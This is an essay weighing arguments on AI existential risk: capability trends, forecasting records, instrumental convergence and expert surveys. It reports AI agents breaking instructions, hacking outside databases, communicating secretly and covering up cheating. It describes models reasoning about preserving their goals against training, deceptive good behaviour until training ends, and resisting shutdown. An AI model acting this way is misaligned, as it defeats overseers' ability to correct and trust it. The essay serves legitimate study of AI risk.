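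Two people can look at the same model and be impressed by different things. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 by email with the blogger Scott Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

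### Engineering and philosophy

The distinction between these habits goes back to *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt about two approaches to the dangers of machine learning. People who take the "engineering" approach study existing systems and worry about faults that are already serious or look likely to grow. People who take the "philosophy" approach think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no present system could carry out. Continuing a trend and treating failures as limits both belong to the engineering approach because they start from existing systems, while reasoning from a limit case belongs to the philosophy approach.

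Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers lean too far towards engineering. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) draws on a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a different kind of behaviour. For example, enough uranium packed together starts a chain reaction that a small amount does not. Steinhardt argues that AI has already gone through several such changes. One was the rise of machine learning, which researchers had discussed since the 1950s but became the dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s.

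Changes like these are a problem for both engineering habits. Someone who treated machine learning's early failures as permanent would have been wrong. Continuing a trend also works badly when an ability is close to zero in every model tested so far, because the trend is flat and can't be used to predict a later jump.

Thought experiments might help predict behavior that present AI systems don't yet show. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, adds them to the two usual starting points for prediction, existing AI systems and human beings. Suppose a model has goals its developers didn't intend, and knows that they will retrain it if they notice. It would then have a reason to behave well until training ended. No trend measured on the models of 2022 could have shown how likely this was, because those models knew too little about their own situation to behave this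 way. Steinhardt expected future systems to fail in strange ways like this, and thought some failures might arrive too quickly for anyone to wait for evidence before responding.

A commenter on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* objected that all the evidence for sudden changes came from observing real systems, which is the engineering approach, and that nobody had shown philosophers predict such changes any better. The reply was that each approach has its strengths, and that people in machine learning should move from about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy to something closer to half and half.

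The reader had a point, because past surprises are a reason to expect more surprises but not any particular one. A thought experiment can identify a failure worth testing for, but finding out whether it occurs takes observation. Steinhardt accepts much of this. His biggest disagreement with the philosophy camp is that he thinks findings about present systems apply surprisingly well to later ones.

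### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker thinks most such scenarios are "preposterous". He turned down the debate and offered four written arguments instead. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander answered the arguments before the end of September, and Pinker replied at length in November.

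In the first of his four arguments, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power which may be extrapolated" from animals through people to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not ..." and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

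Alexander quotes this passage in his reply and says that his own case needs nothing so ambitious. It comes down to three premises:

1. Each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the one before.
2. The process that produced these improvements will go on producing them.
3. There is no good reason to think that it will stop at or below the human level.

If all three are true, AI will at some point be more intelligent than people. This would establish most of the first premise of the AI risk argument, but not the other four.

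Pinker and Alexander are partly arguing about different kinds of reasoning. Pinker mainly criticises extreme scenarios, and his example of a preposterous one is an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. In a 2023 passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he similarly complained that discussions of AI risk had lost touch with all knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". Alexander's three premises describe a trend, so someone could dismiss the paperclip scenario and still accept all three.

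#### Is intelligence one quantity?

Alexander's main answer is that, as a matter of common sense, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means exactly. He also gives evidence that "intelligence" refers to something real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

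Alexander also cites a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a person. Size, too, isn't a single quantity, since a snake is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that vague words can be useless for close comparisons and still work well for extreme ones.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, gives another argument against the idea of a single scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extrapolated to later models. The essay objects that school grade levels measure a distance only if children develop along one dimension, rather than through a series of different changes that happen to come in order.

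This is a good objection to drawing a straight line through school grades, but it barely weakens Alexander's argument. He only needs to rank models, and a statistical factor like the one Ruan and colleagues found lets us do that. His first premise would be true even if nobody could say how much more intelligent GPT-6 is than GPT-3.

The difficulty comes when Alexander compares models with people. Today's models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so no single ranking includes both. Alexander grants this, but answers that if models keep improving, they will eventually overtake people even at the things they do relatively badly. This follows only if their weakest abilities don't level off below the human level. A factor that explains 80% of the variation leaves 20% unexplained, and the tests may not cover every ability that matters. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores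 the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, asks, "Smarter at what?" For the AI risk argument, the abilities that matter are the ones an AI would need to win a conflict with people, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

#### Do knowledge and experiment limit what intelligence can do?

Pinker is right that no amount of thinking can replace observation. A drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, however clever its designers are. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania takes the related view that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, which he reached before discussing it with Pinker.

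How much this limits an AI depends on the work. If a fraction *f* of a project's time is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up, an AI that did all the thinking instantly could make the project go at most 1/*f* times as fast. That limit is twice as fast if experiments take half the time, and 20 times as fast if they take a twentieth. Developing a new medicine is probably closer to the first case, while much of software and nearly all of mathematics, where a computer can check the result at once, are closer to the second or beyond it. Intelligence can also reduce *f*, because a better scientist needs fewer experiments.

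The need for experiments is a reason to expect uneven progress and to doubt stories in which an AI invents a new physics overnight. But people depend on observation too, so it isn't a reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. The AI risk argument requires only an AI that could prevail over people, whose own knowledge is incomplete, so the AI wouldn't need to know everything.

#### What the record from GPT-2 to GPT-6 shows

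Alexander's strongest evidence is the record of failed predictions. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and he writes that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another kind of mistake: models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon. He wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". When Alexander answered Pinker's letter, he reported that an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

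Pinker accepts part of this. In his September letter, he admits underestimating how capable language models would become, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He now takes seriously the dangers of AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents.

The record shows that, at least for failures of this kind, a mistake made by one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will make it too. The record gives less support to Alexander's third premise. He argues that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including just below the human level. That is true, but it also means nobody has a compelling argument for placing it far above the human level. People who don't know where the ceiling is should spread their probability over many possible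 heights, and can reasonably do so in different ways.

### A trend with three possible continuations

In March 2025 the testing organisation METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated how long a task could take people before a given model failed at it half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025. It had doubled roughly every seven months.

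Three more doublings give eight hours, a full working day, in November 2026. This is probably too low for the best models now, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was already nearly five hours, about twice what the trend implied. The table shows projections from eight hours, a convenient starting point, under three alternative assumptions: the length keeps doubling every seven months, it follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at one working month (167 hours), or it stops growing now.

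| Date | Doubling continues | Levels off at one working month | Stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| December 2027 | 26 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| December 2028 | 86 hours | 59 hours | 8 hours |
| December 2029 | 283 hours | 107 hours | 8 hours |
| December 2030 | 927 hours | 143 hours | 8 hours |

(The middle column uses the standard logistic formula, *K* / (1 + (*K*/8 − 1) × 2^(−*t*/7)), where *K* is the ceiling of 167 hours and *t* is the number of months since December 2026.)

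If growth stopped now, a year of new models would probably be enough to show it. The other two assumptions are much harder to tell apart, because their forecasts differ by only about two hours after a year, and METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty. By the end of 2030 the forecasts differ by a factor of more than six, with AI able to do a five-month software project under one assumption and a project of just under a month under the other. Two readers could therefore agree on every measurement made so far and still disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2030.

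These readers make different assumptions about where growth stops, and the past trend provides little evidence about that. One rough rule, from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's lifetime. A trend that has lasted nearly eight years would then have about a two-in-three chance of lasting another four. This gives some support to a reader who expects the doubling to continue until 2030, but leaves a one-in-three chance that it won't.

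A better method is to ask what drives the growth. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If, for illustration, every doubling of task length took three times the resources, the seven doublings needed to get from 8 hours to about 1,000 would take more than 2,000 times as much. Better algorithms would reduce that amount, but someone who expects the doubling to continue has to believe that money, chips and ideas together can keep up, which people can at least investigate.

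A reader may also accept the fastest growth in the table and still deny that it leads to catastrophe, and no column in the table can settle that disagreement. In the 2026 essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", Dean Ball takes the trend seriously without reaching Alexander's conclusion. Ball recalls that GPT-2 failed when he tried it on simple classification tasks for policy research. By 2023 such tasks were trivial for models, and he began to think that real artificial intelligence might be near. METR's measure is also narrow. It covers well-defined tasks that an AI completes half the time, and few employers would leave an AI unsupervised on a job it fails that often.

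### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants, including AI experts and superforecasters, gave probabilities in advance. This makes it a fairer test than a dispute between two writers. When the institute later checked the questions that had resolved, it found that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and that the superforecasters were further off.

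The forecasts were most clearly wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
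|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The actual top score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual top score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual top score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each of these four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Their four successes are correlated, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. Since the two groups were about equally accurate overall, the superforecasters were presumably more accurate on other subjects.

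These results bear on the first premise of the AI risk argument, that people will build AI far more capable than themselves. They are a reason to expect such AI sooner than either group did in 2022, and to trust the superforecasters a little less about its timing. But the experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and a difference that large may not come from disagreement about the speed of progress. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters from the tournament, also expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

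The superforecasters expected the Olympiad result to take a little over four times as long as it did. The median date those 2023 skeptics gave for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2450. If that forecast was too slow by the same factor, a crude correction moves the date to roughly 2120, more than three centuries earlier but still after 2100. Nobody knows whether an error about a mathematics contest carries over to such a different question, but even a reader who assumes it does won't necessarily arrive at the concerned group's view, which put the date at 2045.

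The extinction forecasts remain almost untested. Four years without a catastrophe would be nearly certain whether the risk by 2100 is 3% or 0.38%, so they don't support one group's forecast over the other's.

Some forecasts by people concerned about AI risk will soon face a test like the one the Olympiad provided. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, describes AI development running out of control and, in one of its endings, an AI that kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. As Pinker points out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario's leap in capability when they published it, though their median dates were somewhat later. If the leap doesn't come in 2027, that will be evidence against their judgment of timing but, like the Olympiad result, little evidence about whether a superhuman AI would want to kill people.

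### Whether each side extrapolates selectively

Each side can accuse the other of extrapolating only the trends that suit its view. People concerned about AI risk can say that skeptics expect society to carry on much as before but don't expect AI to keep progressing as it has. Skeptics can reply that the concerned expect AI's abilities to keep growing but don't expect AI to stay mostly obedient.

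#### Skeptics and social continuity

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reasons openly from social continuity. Its two writers spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental collapse, and concluded that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit and that the remedies are less sweeping. Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes experience from imagination. He calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because they all involve assumptions nobody can test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

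It can be reasonable to trust one trend more than another. Societies have absorbed new technologies for centuries, often slowly, while METR's trend is less than eight years old. A skeptic who gives more weight to the longer record is following a rule that would still apply if the longer record were the frightening one.

Throughout that record, people were the most capable beings, so it is strong evidence about what happens when people adopt a powerful tool. It is disputed whether the record is also evidence about what happens when something becomes more capable than people. A skeptic who rejects the first premise of the AI risk argument can rely on the record without contradiction. A skeptic who accepts the premise, as most of the 2023 skeptics did, needs another reason to think that society would cope, such as that it would have time to adapt. Those skeptics did give such reasons, so the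 charge of selective extrapolation does not fit them well. They projected both trends but expected AI to take over important work slowly.

#### The concerned and obedient models

Present models mostly do what people ask, and there is some evidence that they are getting safer. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) notes that independent evaluations found newer models often doing better than their predecessors on safety tests while also becoming more capable. Someone who extrapolates the trend in capability to 2030 should explain why they don't also extrapolate the trend in safety.

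One answer is that AI systems do not always behave well. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases, communicated secretly and covered up cheating. The *Breakthrough Journal* article accepts these facts but sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. *The Korea Times* attributes such incidents more to flaws in oversight and engineering than to mysterious new abilities.

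The number of incidents can rise even as models improve. If the rate of misbehaviour per task halves in a year while the number of tasks grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents. Longer tasks may also give each failure more time to do harm before anyone notices. An average score on a safety test is therefore a poor guide to the worst outcome, which is what the AI risk argument is about.

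The more radical answer is that good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is safe, because an AI with dangerous goals would also behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. This happens in *AI 2027*, where people believe they have solved alignment shortly before the AI turns on them. People who give this answer are reasoning from an extreme case instead of extrapolating from the trend. That can be legitimate because, as Steinhardt argued, no measurement on weak systems can show what a system would do once it could overpower humans.

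But the answer is only as strong as the assumption that dangerous goals would stay hidden. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such goals, and that harmless models never cause alarm. If a year of testing would reveal dangerous goals half the time, a year without alarm should lower the estimate to about 11%. If it would reveal them only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. The estimate should stay at exactly 20% only for someone who thinks testing could never reveal anything. Anyone who treats the Hugging Face incident as a warning can't hold that view, so a year without alarm should make them at least slightly less worried.

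The same standard applies to skeptics who blame each new incident on poor engineering. If they wouldn't accept any misbehaviour by a model as evidence of dangerous goals, they can't treat its good behaviour as evidence of safe ones.

Someone who extrapolates every current trend would expect AI in 2030 to be far more capable than today's and to follow instructions more reliably on average, and would expect society to have partly adapted to it. Whether that world is safe depends on why the models follow instructions. If obedience is a stable feature of how they work, greater capability need not weaken it. But if they obey because it serves some other goal, they could stop when obeying no longer serves that goal.

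## Whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent

People disagree about premise 2 of the AI risk argument, that AI will pursue goals of its own. Many skeptics doubt that AI systems have goals or ever will, and an AI without goals could not obey for the sake of some other goal. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* groups AI with the printing press, railroads and nuclear energy, as a powerful technology that needs sensible rules. Many concerned people think advanced AI would be more like a new species.

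### Tools, agents and goals

A system has a *goal* if it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome and tries something else when an action fails. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal through steps it chooses itself. A *tool* is something people use for their own purposes, and it does nothing when nobody is using it.

A thermostat barely counts as having a goal. It turns on the heating when a room is cold, but if someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps sending the same signal. A chess program does have a goal, since it compares millions of continuations and finds a new plan when its opponent spoils the old one. But it is an agent only in chess and otherwise a tool, because its only possible actions are moves on the board. It has no representation of its power supply and can't stop anyone from unplugging it.

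An AI system can be both a tool and an agent. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write, run and test software for hours, chooses its own steps, changes its approach when a test fails, and acts on real computers. It is also a tool, because a programmer gives it a task and it normally stops when the task is done. A company is both too. Its owners use it to make money, yet it can pursue profit for a century, replace everyone who works for it and fight attempts to break it up.

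The AI risk argument depends on whether an AI would have goals of its own, meaning goals it would keep pursuing after the people in charge wanted it to stop. Thermostats and chess programs have no such goals, and coding agents normally don't either, but companies sometimes do.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. One is the drives of evolved creatures, which apply in every context and come with a sense of self and an impulse to survive. The other is the targets of programmed systems, which are narrow, depend on context and involve no wish to go on existing. He thinks most stories of AI takeover treat these targets as drives. He also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of specialised models, each started on demand for a brief task, with no lasting entity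 that could have a drive.

The example of the company makes Drexler's point less reassuring. A company's parts also come and go, yet it preserves its aims in contracts, budgets and records. A group of short-lived models that read and update the same plan could preserve an aim in much the same way. But companies have owners who want them to last, and a group of models has nothing comparable unless its developers or its training supply it.

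### Agency without consciousness

Some skeptics reject the risk because they doubt machines will be sentient (able to feel). Rosenberg and colleagues quote Gus, a skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who called extinction from superintelligent AI a "sentience risk" and wasn't sure AI would ever become sentient. Gus added that one might simply call it "independent agency".

Sentience and agency are different, though. A chess program beats people without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything, and a company can ruin a competitor even though only its staff have feelings. Even deception doesn't require awareness, as Boudry illustrates with a moth whose wing pattern fools predators without the moth knowing it. Doubts about machine consciousness are therefore a poor reason to reject premise 2, although they matter for whether people have moral obligations to AI systems.

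Boudry rejects the premise without relying on such doubts. He argues that the moth's genes benefit from deception, because genes for a better disguise spread, whereas a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives a user. He limits this claim to models already in use. The limit matters because during training, developers reinforce whatever earns a high score, which can include tricks that the scoring failed to detect.

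### Instrumental convergence, step by step

People who expect AI to seek power mostly rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. On this view, an AI wouldn't need to be ambitious to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the claim with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off.

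To support the AI risk argument, the reasoning needs four steps:

1. The AI has a goal and chooses actions that serve it.
2. Whatever the goal is, some means will usually help: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.
3. The AI will therefore pursue those means.
4. It will pursue them so far that people permanently lose control.

Thorstad observes that many authors state only that such means would be useful, then assume that an AI would pursue them. He also notes that it isn't obvious that future AI systems will behave as if they were maximising a goal.

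The claim that the means are useful is the least controversial step, but it has exceptions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he adds that it is not always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants.

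Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the claim in 2021. In their model, as Thorstad explains it, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, is higher the more the agent values later rewards. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have.

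Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, and the formula gives that state a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to any of ten others, and stay in the best of them, has a power of 10/11. For a very patient agent, being switched off is the best choice in only about one case in eleven.

Thorstad answers by imagining Dreamland, a place an agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains a hundred states, entering it has a power of about 100/101, so by the same reasoning most agents should prefer it to any other option. If they would, developers have an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless. But if agents wouldn't prefer Dreamland because its states are so similar, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent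 will do.

His deeper objection is that training doesn't assign goals at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but that doesn't make her lucky to have met someone who prefers to help, because people learn their values. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with random goals would usually avoid being switched off, but not how closely a trained AI resembles such an agent.

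The last step, from wanting some power to taking all of it, is the hardest to establish. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human control, or so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss of human control. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct such priorities. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. But the thesis is about what is possible, so it can't show that a dangerous combination is likely.

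### Four objections and the replies to them

#### Few goals require human extinction

Very few of the countless goals an AI could have include killing everyone. Gus thought a sentient AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hostile, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, which he expected some other skeptics to find high. Blake, another skeptic, drew a comparison with how people treat cockroaches. They kill the ones in their kitchens, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth.

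The concerned participants replied that an AI could cause human extinction without aiming to. Humans might compete with it for resources, try to switch it off, or die as a side effect of its projects. In the passage of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining people when it finds them "too much of an impediment". The comparison with cockroaches is reassuring mainly because cockroaches do well where people live. Many other species died out when people took over their land, though few of those people meant them harm.

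Counting goals can't settle this objection, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Skeptics argue that few goals involve extinction, and Turner's theorem implies that many goals favour staying switched on, but neither count measures how likely an AI is to have such a goal.

#### AI did not evolve

In the 2022 exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the biological reasoning for this objection. Animals had to compete for scarce resources, so they evolved a drive to acquire them and keep them from others. In social species, this drive led to pecking orders. Developers select AI for its usefulness to people, which should favour the opposite traits.

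This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines will inherit human ambition, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on inheritance. The robot avoids being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) responds that natural selection is a proven source of selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. That is a fair comparison of the evidence, but power-seeking could have other sources even if selection is the best documented.

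Selection might also come to shape AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition could weaken safety measures until the AI systems that spread are those best at gaining influence. *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and people lose control.

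Boudry replies that all present AI is domesticated. He argues that breeders produced docile dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics, so developers may not need to understand a model's inner workings to make it docile. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so he and his critics agree that such AI would be dangerous and differ mainly on how close it is. His comparison with dogs is also weak because a capable AI might work out that developers are looking for signs of aggression and hide them, which a puppy can't do.

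#### Deception and violence are costly

Ash, a skeptic, pointed out that even predators are careful about when they attack, because fighting takes energy and can go wrong. Dean, another skeptic, argued that a deceptive AI would probably perform worse than an honest one because deception also takes effort, and that people would catch any AI that was not yet superintelligent.

How much this matters depends on how likely the AI is to succeed in taking control. Suppose an AI could achieve 60% of its goal by cooperating with people, all of it by taking control, and nothing if it tried to take control and failed. If it cared only about that goal, it would have reason to try only if its chance of success was above 60%. The skeptics are therefore probably right about weak systems, but their objection becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable. Tarsney similarly concludes that instrumental convergence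 is a better guide to how agents behave when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The same calculation suggests two ways to prevent conflict. People can offer an AI more for cooperating, so that it would need a higher chance of success to make conflict worthwhile, or they can lower its chance of success. Stella, a concerned participant, thought skeptics had a good argument that a large community of AI systems with different interests might have reason to uphold the existing order against any one of them.

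#### Human data teaches human values

One skeptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power but wasn't alarmed, because it would descend from systems trained on human data with pro-human goals. Thorstad gives a small demonstration of the underlying idea, using Russell's hypothetical AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect people to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

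Concerned people reply that a system can learn to behave well in training and pursue something else in new situations. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Stella added that a model might copy what people do without copying the mental processes behind it, so its behavior could stop resembling theirs in unfamiliar circumstances.

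Thorstad is right that the key collector was a very simple system and that any current language model could explain its mistake. But GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what the model knows about human values, and a model could know about them without acting on them. Better evidence comes from how models behave when they have a task to finish and a forbidden shortcut is available.

### Field's survey of AI experts

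In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on these questions. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements based on objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Each respondent then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

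Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, and the average rating in three professional groups, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

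| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
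| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three professions gave similar answers about whether AI would develop drives for self-preservation. They disagreed far more about whether people could turn an AI off and whether others exaggerate the danger. In this sample, then, the professions differed more over whether people could control an AI agent than over whether AI would become one.

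The two outlooks are also groups of opinions, not people. Field identified them by linking statements whose ratings correlated at 0.25 or higher, and many respondents must have held views from both. For example, 43% thought the risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so roughly a fifth or more agreed with both statements. Another result supports separating agency from consciousness. Most respondents (57%) agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may deserve moral consideration for their own sake, and this opinion was almost unrelated to the others.

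The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more. The 51% who expected drives for self-preservation must therefore include people who knew little or nothing about the argument under that name. They may have met the idea elsewhere or relied on intuition.

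Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. About 23 people (21% of 111) knew the concept well or fairly well. Of these, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, a gap equal to about three people in the smaller group. A correlation also can't show whether unfamiliarity makes people skeptical or worried people read more about AI safety.

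The safety researchers' averages deserve the most caution because probably only seven of them rated the statements. Their averages in the table are all exact sevenths. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 respondents, but the percentages for the different professions all fit a total of 86 people, which would make it eight. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey. The response rate was 10%, so people already interested in the subject may be overrepresented in the other groups too.

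None of the readings had a statistically significant effect on opinions. One was an excerpt from Russell on alignment, and another was a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. The result is weak evidence that arguments don't change experts' minds, especially since the readings took less than five minutes.

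### What AI agents have added to each side's case

Boudry writes that if nobody asks a language model anything, it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". That is true of a chatbot, but companies now also use agents that work for hours on a single instruction. Alexander argues that models that are better at translation and forecasting also tend to be better at planning and long tasks. Companies have a commercial reason to develop agents that need less supervision, since these save more labour. The prediction that AI will remain a passive tool has therefore become harder to defend.

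Skeptics can still make a narrower claim, that these agents pursue goals people gave them and stop when the work is finished. Most of the evidence about agents is compatible with this. METR's trend, for example, concerns assigned tasks and doesn't show that a model would keep pursuing a goal after someone told it to stop.

The Hugging Face incident is harder for skeptics, because nobody had told the agents to hack into outside systems. A commenter on Boudry's essay argued that the hacking amounted to self-preservation and required competence rather than malice. The agents may still have been pursuing their assigned task too single-mindedly rather than a goal of their own, but instrumental convergence is supposed to begin with harmful means to an ordinary goal. The incident is evidence that AI agents will sometimes use such means, but much weaker evidence that they would go as far as taking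 control from humanity.

In 2023 the skeptics complained that instrumental convergence was a theoretical possibility nobody had demonstrated. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about a future in which developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after the system seeks power by, for example, hacking or acquiring computing resources without permission. Nine of the 11 said this would make them more worried, and the other two said it would make no difference. The Hugging Face agents did some of the hacking described in the question, so such incidents are closer to the demonstration the skeptics asked for than another theoretical argument would be.

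Some models have also reasoned in writing about how to keep training from changing their goals. Concerned people see this as an early case of an AI trying to preserve its goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. Skeptics can answer that the models may be imitating the scheming people and fictional robots in their training text. Boudry compares apparent deception by a language model to an AI professing undying love. He accepts that the imitation can still be worrying, since a model that imitates a deceptive person may do the same damage.

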